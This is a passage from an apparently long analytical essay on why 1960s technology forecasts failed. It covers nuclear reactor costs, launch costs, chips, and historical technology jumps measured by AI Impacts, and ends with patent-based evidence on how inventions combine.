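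Kahn and Wiener wrote that each of these technologies was important enough to make a significant change "by itself". They did not claim, as Musk does, that the technologies would multiply one another, but they did expect the pace of change to keep increasing, and their economic forecast was very optimistic. American output was $692 billion in 1965, or about $3,560 per person. For 2000, they forecast a range from under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion, with a best estimate near the top. At the top of the range, income per person would exceed $15,000, which requires growth of about 4.2% a year for 35 years. Actual growth in income per person was close to the usual 2% a year, so incomes roughly doubled instead of quadrupling.

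*The Futurists*, a mid-1960s essay in Time, reported that scientists at Tempo, General Electric's think tank, estimated that a dozen nuclear stations could supply all of America's electricity. Each would have thirty times the capacity of the Grand Coulee Dam. Waste heat from a station on Mount Wilson, above Los Angeles, was supposed to clear the city's smog.

By 1969, the largest rockets could put a kilogram into orbit for about $5,200 in 2015 dollars. According to *Feasibility Study For Multiply Reusable Space Launch System* (2021), most experts in the early 1970s expected the cost to fall to $2,200 within a few years, and one forecast for the 1980s was $400–600.

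### How many of the forecasts came true?

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast on Kahn and Wiener's list from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. About 45% of the forecasts met that standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

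Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including materials, defence, health, and infrastructure and transportation. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, so the accuracy rate for the other fields combined must have been below 45%. If a fifth of all the forecasts were about computers and communication, for example, about 36% of the rest were accurate.

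The panel gave its four highest ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. It gave its four lowest to two forecasts of human hibernation, one of cheap missile defence, and one of nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining and excavation.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. The wording is vague, and they denied trying to predict the future. But Muehlhauser points out that they gave roughly even odds to a separate list of 25 "substantially less likely" innovations, so they must have thought the main hundred much more likely than that. He also warns that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same forecasts, so we can't tell whether anyone would have done better.

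The economist John Kay came to a similar conclusion without a panel. Someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. He suggests that progress in electronics may have led people to overestimate how fast everything else was changing.

Some of the forecasts were right except for their timing. Companies did develop reusable boosters, but not until the 2010s. The delay matters a great deal here because inputs that arrive forty years apart don't produce a period of simultaneous advance.

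### Why reactors became more expensive

Analysts usually compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if builders could finish it overnight and pay no interest. The figures below come from *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) and are in 2010 dollars per kilowatt of capacity, except for China's. Those come from a separate dataset and are best compared only with each other.

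| | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 1,000 (1960s) | up to nearly 11,000 (finished after 1979); 7,730 (Vogtle 3 and 4, finished in the 2020s) |
| Japan | 1,300–2,400 (begun by the late 1970s) | 2,200–5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) |
| South Korea | 3,500 (begun in 1972) | 1,690 (begun in 1997); 1,762–2,061 (begun 2008–13) |
| China | 5,180 (begun in 1987) | about 1,300 (newest domestic design) |

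In France, nuclear construction costs at least doubled between the 1960s and the 2000s, according to *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025). They rose mainly when the French switched to larger and more complicated designs, and were fairly stable while builders repeated the same design.

Regulation is the best-known cause of the American increase. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compiled costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. By their figures, American reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction had already risen from 21 in 1971 to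 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new rules to half-built plants, so builders sometimes had to tear out and redo finished work.

But costs were rising well before the accident. A government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* put the increase at 15–20% in the single year to March 1968, partly because labour, materials and borrowing had become more expensive for power stations of every kind. Among reactors begun from 1967 onwards and finished before Three Mile Island, costs rose by 190%, according to the Cato Institute's *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?*

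The lack of standard designs was another cause. Four American manufacturers sold dozens of different designs, so builders had little chance to learn from repetition. South Korea chose one design in 1984 and built it repeatedly, under a single utility. But repeating a design didn't lower costs in America. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that costs rose with experience for all four of the standard designs that American utilities had used most. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Across 107 American plants, costs more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity, whereas a common engineering guideline assumes a 6% fall.

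Eash-Gates and colleagues traced 72% of the increase in reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. They blame new rules, constant redesign, poor planning and low morale. Even reactors of the same model needed different work at different sites, and that work accounted for much of the expense. In recent projects, workers were up to thirteen times less productive than the industry had estimated.

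The American industry also lost its skills. No company started building a reactor in the United States between the accident and 2009, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. When work started at Vogtle in Georgia, the workforce was inexperienced and some components failed 40–80% of their tests. China, by contrast, had steadily growing demand for electricity, which gave suppliers a reason to invest. Liu and colleagues think China's costs were lower mainly because Chinese firms learned to make parts that had been imported, some at half the price.

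The comparison with Asia has weaknesses. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that independently checked costs from China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, object that overnight cost ignores interest, which is a big expense on a slow project. If a utility borrows at 8% and spends evenly, interest adds about 17% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and 65% to one that takes thirteen. Counting interest makes the American record look even worse, but it doesn't undermine the main lesson from Asia, that nothing in the physics of a reactor forces its cost up.

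### A forty-year wait for cheap launch

The cost of reaching orbit fell about 170-fold between Vanguard, a small American rocket of the late 1950s, and the Saturn V that carried astronauts to the Moon. Harry Jones's *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (2018) shows that rockets introduced between 1970 and 2000 cost $18,500 per kilogram on average, in 2018 dollars, more than three times as much as the Saturn V. The Space Shuttle cost $61,700 per kilogram, roughly a hundred times the $400–600 forecast for the 1980s. SpaceX's Falcon 9 brought the advertised price down to $2,700 in 2010, still above the $2,200 that experts had once expected by the mid-1970s.

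The Shuttle was supposed to be cheap because most of it was reusable. But NASA had to refurbish it extensively between flights. Launch operations also needed about 11,000 people, and NASA had to pay them no matter how rarely the Shuttle flew. With so few flights, each one carried a large share of this fixed cost.

A low launch rate also slows learning. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, used data on more than 4,400 launches to estimate that the average cost per kilogram fell by 21.2% with each doubling of the total payload ever sent to orbit. Before 1989 the fall was only 17% per doubling, according to the University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040*. At that rate, halving the cost takes 3.7 doublings, a roughly thirteenfold increase in total payload. If the world had launched the same tonnage every year from 1960, the total would not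 reach thirteen times its 1970 level until about 2090.

Too few launches can't be the whole explanation for high costs, though. The 1970s had more launches than any other decade up to 2015, yet costs didn't fall. Harry Jones blames much of this on weak competition and on customers who had little reason to push for lower prices. Many rockets derived from missiles, which engineers had designed for performance rather than low cost. The American government, the main customer, wanted reliability above all.

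That preference made sense because the satellites were too expensive to risk on a cheap, unproven rocket. High launch costs made them even more expensive, because engineers packed as much capability as they could into every kilogram. Kremer's O-ring model describes the same trap, in which costly parts make reliability in every other part more valuable. An industry can stay in that trap for a long time even if it already has the technology to get out.

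SpaceX cut costs largely by changing how it designed and made rockets. It did most of the work itself, used nine identical engines on each booster, and chose simplicity over performance. Under NASA's cost model, developing the Falcon 9 in the traditional way would have cost an estimated $1,383 million, but SpaceX spent an estimated $443 million. Reuse had contributed little to the savings by 2018, when SpaceX had reflown only a few boosters.

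Customers haven't all benefited equally. A flight to the International Space Station also needs a capsule, so the cost per kilogram fell about fourfold from the Shuttle, not twentyfold. NASA's spending on commercial launches rose by 2.82% a year after inflation between 1996 and 2024, enough to more than double over the period, according to Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025). The study attributes the rise to providers having little reason to pass on their savings, because there are few of them and NASA will buy launches at almost any price.

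### What the space programme did for chips

The clearest spillover was from rockets and missiles to computing. In the early 1960s the American government bought nearly all integrated circuits. The Air Force used them to guide the Minuteman II missile, and NASA used them in the computer that helped Apollo astronauts navigate to the Moon. Both would pay a lot for electronics that were small, light and reliable. Their orders gave manufacturers money and practice when chips were too expensive for most businesses. By the end of the decade, other customers were buying most of the chips.

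Government orders probably brought cheap chips forward by some years. But chips did not need the space programme to keep improving. The number of transistors on a chip rose about 18,000-fold between 1971 and 2000, although Apollo ended early in that period and Western launch costs hardly changed.

Chipmakers avoided most of the problems that had held back reactors and rockets. They made huge numbers of identical products in factories, so they could correct a mistake in the next batch. A utility might wait ten years to learn whether its design worked, and then build the next plant at a different site under different rules. Chipmakers could also shrink a transistor without making it less useful, whereas a rocket still has to lift every kilogram of its payload. Albright stresses that falling costs let more people experiment with computers, and their discoveries created more demand and further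 improvements. Reactors had no equivalent group of users, since a household can't tell which kind of power station supplied its electricity.

Chips did surprisingly little for nuclear power and spaceflight in return. Engineers designing reactors and rockets had far better computers in 2000 than in 1970, but this did not make construction or launch cheaper, because calculation was not the bottleneck in either industry. A faster computer doesn't help much when welders are waiting for a revised drawing, or when 11,000 people are waiting for the next flight. Computing may have helped more once SpaceX reorganised the work, because SpaceX used automated manufacturing equipment while its competitors still assembled many parts by hand.

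### Would cheap reactors and rockets have made a difference?

One explanation for the disappointing outcome is that energy, space and computing would have compounded if two of them had not stalled. This is clearly right for some of the forecasts. Permanent Moon bases need a great deal of mass in orbit, which no amount of computing can replace. Launch was therefore a bottleneck, and even an 18,000-fold improvement in chips did not make the bases possible.

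The argument for a missed boom is much less convincing for the economy as a whole. American households and firms spend a little under 2% of GDP on electricity. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even free and unlimited electricity would raise output by only about 2%, unless it also led to new uses that were not worthwhile before. Those new uses are the best remaining argument for the missed boom, but countries with cheaper reactors offer little evidence of them. France got most of its electricity from nuclear power, but its growth did not visibly accelerate. South Korea did grow quickly, but it was also catching up with richer countries in many industries unrelated to reactors.

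The other explanation is that these technologies were never strong complements. A chip factory needs electricity, but that electricity can come from coal or gas instead of reactors. Computing was therefore a strong complement to electricity but not to nuclear power. This distinction is easy to miss in a list of promising technologies, because each is usually only one way of providing what people need.

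Kahn and Wiener's most successful forecast was cheap worldwide communication by "satellites, lasers, light pipes, and so forth". Because it didn't depend on satellites alone, it could come true even if launch stayed expensive. Better electronics could also reduce the need for cheaper rockets, because a satellite that handles more calls per kilogram needs less mass in orbit to provide the same service.

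The Falcon 9 provides a partial test because it restarted progress in spaceflight, one of the stalled technologies. The mass launched into orbit grew by 4% a year between 2000 and 2019, then by 31% a year from 2020, according to the University of Cambridge. Much of that mass was communications satellites for large networks, which combine cheap launch with cheap electronics. Within the satellite business, these two technologies look like strong complements, although the boom came a decade after launch prices fell. But the space economy was worth about $600 billion in 2024, or roughly half a percent of world GDP, so even its rapid growth has had little effect on the world economy.

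On balance, the economic disappointment is explained more by weak complementarity, meaning that the three technologies did little to make one another more productive, than by the stalling of nuclear power and spaceflight. The stalling explains why no Moon bases were built. A forecast that extends several trends together can therefore be wrong to assume that the technologies will strengthen one another, or that each will keep advancing.

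If an outcome needs several technologies, a forecaster has to multiply the chances that each will arrive in time. If it needs three and each has a 90% chance, the chance of getting all three is about 73%, assuming they succeed or fail independently. If each has a 45% chance, matching the accuracy of Kahn and Wiener's list, the chance of getting all three is about 9%. Independence seems a reasonable assumption here because reactors and rockets stalled for mostly different reasons, though a war or a depression could delay everything at once.

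If the technologies are weak complements, multiplying their improvements would greatly overstate the result, as in the earlier data centre example, so the forecast can fail even when every trend continues. Whether one stalled technology holds back the rest depends on whether users have a decent alternative, as chipmakers did from 1971 to 2000. Large AI data centres use far more power than the computers of that period, so electricity could constrain computing much more now, whichever kind of power station supplies it.

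## When have several technologies together produced a sudden jump?

Powered flight, high-yielding crops and container shipping each produced a sudden jump when a missing input arrived and made others that had been around for years much more useful. Many forecasts from the 1960s failed because an essential input, such as cheap launch, didn't arrive in time. The three jumps were in quite narrow measures, such as the cargo a docker could move in an hour. Broader quantities like food production and world trade took much longer to respond.

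### Powered flight

An aeroplane needs wings that produce enough lift, a way of keeping it steady, and an engine that is powerful for its weight. Wilbur and Orville Wright left the engine until last. Their early gliders produced much less lift than published tables had led them to expect, so in 1901 they tested model wings in a small wind tunnel and designed better ones. They controlled rolling by twisting the wings, and in 1902 they added a movable rudder. They flew that year's glider hundreds of times.

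By then the Wright brothers could calculate that they needed an engine that produced about 8 horsepower and weighed no more than 200 pounds. No manufacturer would supply one, so their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built a petrol engine that weighed roughly 180 pounds and produced about 12 horsepower. The aircraft weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. On 17 December 1903 it made four flights, the longest covering 852 feet in 59 seconds.

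A way to control the aircraft was probably scarcer than a light engine, because engines were improving anyway because of cars. An engine was the last input the Wrights were missing. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, already had a much better engine than theirs, with 52 horsepower at about the same weight, but his aircraft had a weak frame and no proper control of rolling. It fell into the Potomac river twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew.

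Controlled, powered flight became possible in one morning, but speed didn't jump. The Wrights' Flyer could do about 30 miles an hour, which Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, compares with the fastest ocean liners of 1909. Aircraft then got faster fairly steadily. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that looks for historical evidence about how AI might develop, examined airspeed records from 1903 to 1976. It found only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, made by a British jet in 1956.

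Range grew much faster than speed. A non-stop Atlantic crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles, roughly 10,000 times the Wrights' longest flight in 1903. Aircraft reached that range in 16 years, so range doubled about every 14 months, while speed doubled only twice in the whole period.

The result was a huge jump in a different quantity, the speed of crossing the Atlantic. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts equates the jump to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace calculates that if the Flyer had made the crossing in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. The jump was so large because aircraft had spent 16 years getting faster before they could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic.

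Even this jump had little immediate practical value. Alcock and Brown flew a modified bomber by the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland, as Korzekwa (2022) notes in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*. Airlines didn't offer regular transatlantic passenger flights by aeroplane until 1939.

### Dwarf seed, fertiliser and water

Farmers in the 1950s could already increase their harvests with artificial fertiliser, but traditional wheat and rice plants were tall and tended to topple over when heavily fertilised. Breeders solved this with semi-dwarf varieties, which had shorter, stiffer stalks and put more of their energy into grain. The new seed and extra fertiliser each made the other worth using.

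Water also mattered in this change in farming, which became known as the Green Revolution. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) reports that Asian farmers with irrigated rice fields produced far more food almost at once, as did farmers in the main wheat regions of Asia and Latin America. Many other places gained little at first.

The timing suggests that seed was the last missing input. Wheat yields started to rise in the 1950s in Mexico, where the American scientist Norman Borlaug was breeding improved varieties. They rose in India only in the late 1960s, after India released two semi-dwarf wheats from the Mexican programme in 1965. By 1970 farmers in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal had planted nearly 10 million hectares of high-yielding wheat.

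Gollin and colleagues used the release dates to measure the effect of the new varieties. In 90 developing countries, they compared crops that had received high-yielding varieties with crops in the same country that hadn't. A good monsoon or a general increase in fertiliser use would affect both groups, so it should not distort the comparison. Yields in the two groups had followed the same trend before the releases.

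Yields of the improved crops were on average 9% higher than those of the others ten years after the release, and 75% higher after forty. A farmer who switched could see a jump at the next harvest, but the average rose slowly because farmers adopted the seed at different times and breeders kept improving it. Gollin and colleagues estimate that the new varieties raised yields across all food crops by 44% between 1965 and 2010, or about 0.8% a year, holding land and labour fixed.

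These estimates include the benefit of any extra fertiliser that farmers used because they had better seed. They therefore measure the effect of the whole package, but not how much of the gain came from combining its parts. Gollin and colleagues cite farm-level studies in which the new varieties typically yielded at least 50% more without extra fertiliser or other inputs.

Gollin and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay to the Green Revolution would have left income per person in the developing world 17% lower in 2010. Better harvests let people leave farming for more productive work, and slower population growth accounted for about a fifth of the gain. They estimate that income would have been about 50% lower with no Green Revolution, but warn that this figure is very uncertain, partly because others would probably have bred similar crops eventually.

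Hulten's rule, which weights an industry's improvement by its share of the economy, helps explain why seed benefited these countries' economies so much more than computers benefited America's. Farming employed a large share of their workers, whereas computers were only 2–3% of American GDP. Still, the countries that specialised in wheat, rice and maize did not begin to grow faster than the others until about ten years after 1965.

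### Boxes, cranes and agreed sizes

Until the 1950s, dockers moved most cargo piece by piece, in barrels, sacks and crates. Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2015), in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, report that ships often spent two-thirds of their productive time in port. At that ratio, eliminating the time at sea would have allowed only 50% more voyages, while eliminating the time in port would have tripled the number. In a 1964 estimate of the cost of shipping a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France, port costs made up 49% of the total and the ocean voyage 24%.

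American, British and French railway companies experimented with sealed cargo boxes before the Second World War, but they had no suitable cranes, and dock unions opposed the change. In April 1956 Malcom McLean, who owned a trucking company, sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston on a converted oil tanker. The voyage saved a lot of money even though McLean had to use cranes designed for other work.

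The other inputs took another ten years. In January 1959 the first crane built for containers began operating, lifting a 40,000-pound box every three minutes. That is 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times what a gang of dockers could manage. Shipping lines were still using boxes of different sizes, so one company's crane or truck might not fit another's containers. The American government set standard sizes in 1961, and the International Organization for Standardization agreed on standards for size, strength and lifting in 1964–65. Container services between America and Europe began in 1966.

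Dock productivity then rose nearly 18-fold, from 1.7 tons per docker per hour in 1965 to 30 tons in 1970–71, according to figures the consultancy McKinsey compiled for Britain and Europe. The average ship more than doubled in size over the same years, because owners no longer had to worry about a big ship sitting in port for weeks. The journey between Europe and Australia fell from 70 days to 34.

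Containers spread more gradually. They carried about 20% of the British trade suited to containers in 1967 and about 80% by 1973. They came into use in 122 countries between 1966 and 1983.

Bernhofen and colleagues give two very different estimates of how much containers increased trade. The larger one compares pairs of countries that had both adopted containers with pairs that hadn't. Among 22 industrial countries, it implies that trade in a typical product was 1,240% higher 15 years after adoption, a more than thirteenfold increase. Containers can hardly have raised trade as a whole by that much, since total world trade grew only about sevenfold between the early 1960s and 1990, from all causes. Some countries may also have built container ports because their trade was already growing.

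The smaller estimate comes from comparing products within the same pairs of countries. In 1968 German engineers listed which goods would fit in containers. After both countries in a pair adopted containers, trade in those goods rose by 17.4% more than trade in other goods. The difference appeared within five years and didn't widen significantly afterwards. Bernhofen and colleagues think this estimate is more likely to be causal, because a general trade boom should affect both kinds of goods. But the estimate misses any benefit that both kinds shared, such as better railway links to the port, so the full effect was probably larger than 17.4%.

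Forecasters knew about the cranes, ships and standards behind container shipping, but few expected the combination to change what countries traded. Bernhofen and colleagues quote the historian Marc Levinson, who found that studies in the 1960s assumed existing trade patterns would continue as cargo gradually moved into containers.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts has made the most systematic search for jumps like these. Its researchers collected historical records for 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the temperature at which materials superconduct (carry electricity without resistance). They measured each jump by how early it came:

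size of jump in years = (new record − previous record) / earlier progress per year − years since the previous record

Suppose a record had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and now stands at 800. The rise of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years and large if it is worth more than 100. It calls a jump "robust" if its researchers judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

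Measuring a jump in years of progress at the previous rate makes it look bigger in fields where progress had been slow. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, so an increase of nearly 60 degrees in 1987 counts as 140 years of progress. In a field that was doubling every year, a tenfold improvement would count as about three years.

The study found ten events that caused large, robust jumps and 53 that caused smaller or less clear ones. AI Impacts doesn't sort the ten by cause, so the last column below is an editorial judgement based mainly on Grace's descriptions.

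| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Main cause (editorial judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 | Larger budget |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | Larger budget |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Combination |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Combination |
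| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Larger budget |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | Combination |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 | Larger budget, helped by a new design theory |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 | Discovery, with a very large budget |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | Combination |
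| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | Discovery |

### What caused the ten jumps?

Four of the ten seem to have happened mainly because someone decided to build something much bigger. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a giant ship was a good idea. It lost money for years. Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. It was inaccurate and carried a small payload, and Grace suggests that armies could have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to. "Budget" is a loose label for this group, since the motives included a pharaoh's ambition and a wartime wish to frighten Parisians.

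The two discoveries followed surprises in basic science. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, which releases far more energy from a given weight than any chemical explosive. Grace says that a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, and that the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The work on superconductors cost much less. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected kind of ceramic that superconducted at around 30 degrees above absolute zero, and the following year a related material superconducted at more than 90 degrees above it.

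The other four fit the threshold pattern, in which a product becomes possible only once each input is good enough. Telegraphs already worked on land, but crossing the Atlantic also required a cable that could work on the seabed and a ship that could lay it. The 1866 cable was about twice as heavy as the first, and the *Great Eastern* laid it. Grace doubts that the project strictly needed such a large ship. She gives more weight to Cyrus Field, the businessman who kept raising money after repeated failures, so budget mattered here too.

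Intercontinental missiles needed rockets, guidance and a warhead, but Grace attributes the jump to the rocket alone. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to reach roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Aircraft were far slower, so the first rockets with enough range were bound to be hundreds of years ahead of the trend in speed. She points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the jump, which is unusual among these cases and encouraging for forecasters.

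But all four combinations involve the speed of getting something across the Atlantic. A new kind of vehicle or cable must span the whole ocean to count, so it can improve for years without affecting the record and then beat every existing method as soon as it can cross. AI Impacts included three such speed trends among its 38. If it had included fewer, the list might contain almost no combinations. The four cases are good evidence that thresholds can cause jumps, but weak evidence about how often combinations cause them elsewhere.

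None of the ten clearly shows several improvements multiplying one another either, or a feedback loop like the weak one between steam and railways. Progress did often speed up after a jump. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year after 1987, compared with 0.41 before. Korzekwa suggests that the first version of a new technology leaves many easy improvements for others to find, which would explain a burst of progress without advances in related fields.

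Jumps were also concentrated in trends that tracked features of individual products, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for all the others. AI Impacts found no such jump in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, or in the total capacity of transatlantic cables between 1956 and 2018. The two AI trends it studied, in chess and image recognition, had none either.

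### How common are jumps?

AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 32% of the trends it studied. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this isn't the rate for technology in general. They describe their figures as a loose upper bound.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the 50 (24%) as big discontinuities.

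Sempere guessed that a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives 4 out of 50, or 8%. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already studied seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had a big jump, and had confirmed a large, robust jump in three of them. The same proportion of all 12 would be about five out of 50, or 10%. Seven cases are too few to test the guess well, but the two figures are close, and both are far below 32%.

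Sempere's spreadsheet, *Added techprior database* (2020), gives a reason for each rating, and the reasons are as varied as those for AI Impacts' ten. Aluminium became cheap through the combination of one process for refining the ore and another for extracting the metal. Radar improved very quickly because several countries were developing it during a war. For aviation, he credits the Wrights, whom he calls "more analytical and capable than any before them". Both lists include nuclear weapons and aviation, but Sempere dates aviation's jump to the Wrights, while AI Impacts dates it to 1919.

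Sempere made all the judgements himself, which is a weakness of his method. He says his interest in discontinuities may lead him to see too many of them. His list, though broad, also misses important cases such as container shipping and high-yielding crops.

### Remembered successes and convenient measures

Flight, dwarf wheat and containers are famous because they worked. Nobody has made a comparable list of cases where several promising inputs were combined and little came of it. That list would include Langley's aeroplane, the *Great Eastern* as a passenger ship, and many projects that have been forgotten.

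Without that list, we can't work out how likely a combination is to cause a jump. Suppose that 40% of jumps come from combinations, as in the table. If 40% of gradual improvements do too, then seeing a combination doesn't make a jump any more likely. The share could easily be that high, since almost every product depends on several technologies. AI Impacts and Sempere both estimate how often technologies jump, but neither estimates how often combinations cause jumps.

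Famous inventions can also look more sudden than they were. Korzekwa found that lesser-known advances often came shortly before the celebrated one and made the measured jump much smaller. The Haber process for making fertiliser, for instance, followed two other new processes within about ten years. He admits that his examples are a biased sample, since most started as suggestions for AI Impacts' study.

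Whether we find a sudden jump can depend even more on which quantity we measure than on which case we choose. Nuclear weapons were 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was quicker for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The result can also depend on the trend we assume for a given quantity. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if we expect ships to grow linearly or exponentially. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and it was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend.

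A commenter on Sempere's post objected that almost anything can be made to look continuous with enough hindsight, and suggested asking whether a change came too fast for the people affected to react. That is a sensible question for a government or an army, but it is harder to answer with a graph. It is just as easy to read too much into a jump. AI Impacts found about 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, so someone who follows 100 similar trends for ten years should expect to see one. If that person picks out the trend afterwards and attributes the jump to converging technologies, the explanation may sound convincing even if convergence had nothing to do with it.

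## How strongly does progress in one technology speed progress in another?

The history of steam, electricity and flight contains many examples of one technology helping another, but they can't show how strong the effect usually is. Economists and physicists have tried to measure it across many fields, mostly by studying patents. They find that inventors produce more when the fields they draw on are advancing. But the effect mostly reaches neighbouring fields, and despite it, further progress has still required more and more researchers.

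### General-purpose technologies and their users

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard theory of general-purpose technologies in 1995. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) note in *AI in Science* that such a technology keeps improving while it prompts inventions in the industries that use it.

Better products also encourage progress in the technologies they use. When chips improve, a hearing-aid company can design a smaller device. The company then sells more hearing aids and buys more chips, which gives the chipmaker more reason to improve its chips again.

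However, neither company has enough incentive to innovate as much as would be best for everyone. The chipmaker can't charge for all the value that the hearing-aid engineers add, and the hearing-aid company gains nothing when its orders lead to better chips for radios. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that firms would tend to invent too little, too late. A customer willing to pay a lot early on, as the Air Force and NASA were for chips, can partly solve the problem. The theory explains why a feedback loop might exist and still be weak, but measuring its strength requires data.

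### More combinations than anyone can try

A more ambitious theory assumes that new inventions combine earlier ones. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If a combination can include any number of ideas, n ideas make 2^n combinations, so ten make 1,024 and twenty make over a million. Growth would soon explode if it depended on the number of possible combinations.

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) modeled how existing ideas combine into new ones, comparing the process to an agricultural research station that crosses existing plants to get new ones. He concluded that growth is ultimately limited more by our ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones than by our ability to come up with them. The station can quickly list a huge number of possible crosses, but it has to plant each one it wants to test.

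Most combinations of ideas are bad. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, recalls the economist George Akerlof asking whether most of the huge number of possible combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones then worked out how quickly the best recipe improves as people try more of them. If recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, in which very good recipes are very rare, the best of K recipes is about ln K times as good as the average. With ten ingredients, the best of the 1,024 possible recipes is about 7 times as good as the average. With twenty ingredients, there are about a thousand times as many recipes, but the best is only about 14 times as good as the average. The quality of the best recipe therefore rises in proportion to the number of ingredients. If that number grows by 2% a year, productivity also grows by a steady 2% a year, even though the number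 of combinations grows much faster.

This result depends on how rare excellent ideas are. With a Pareto distribution, which has many more extreme values, the same increase in the number of recipes would make growth faster than exponential. Jones also assumes that researchers evaluate every recipe they could make from the ingredients they have studied. Adding a 21st ingredient means evaluating another million recipes, and adding a 31st means another billion. The model therefore assumes away much of the limit that Weitzman considered most important.

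Researchers also have to know about ideas before they can combine them. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, model a researcher whose knowledge grows more slowly than the world's. If it grows with the square root of the total, for example, someone who knows 10 ideas when the world has 100 would know only 100 when the world has 10,000. They cite evidence that researchers now finish PhDs later and work in larger teams, as one would expect if each person could master a shrinking share of what is known.

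### What inventors actually combine

The US Patent Office gives each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it new, from a list of about 161,000. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) found that 77% of the patents granted between 1790 and 2010 had at least two codes. Nearly half of 19th-century patents had only one code, compared with about 12% by 2010. Until about 1870, the number of codes in use grew about as fast as the number of patents. Then new codes became much rarer, while inventors kept finding new ways to combine existing technologies.

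About 60% of new patents have a combination of technology codes that no earlier patent had, and this share has barely changed in almost two hundred years. The codes make about 13 billion possible pairs, yet the Patent Office had granted fewer than ten million patents by 2017. New combinations have therefore grown in step with the number of patents rather than the number of possible combinations, which fits Weitzman's argument.

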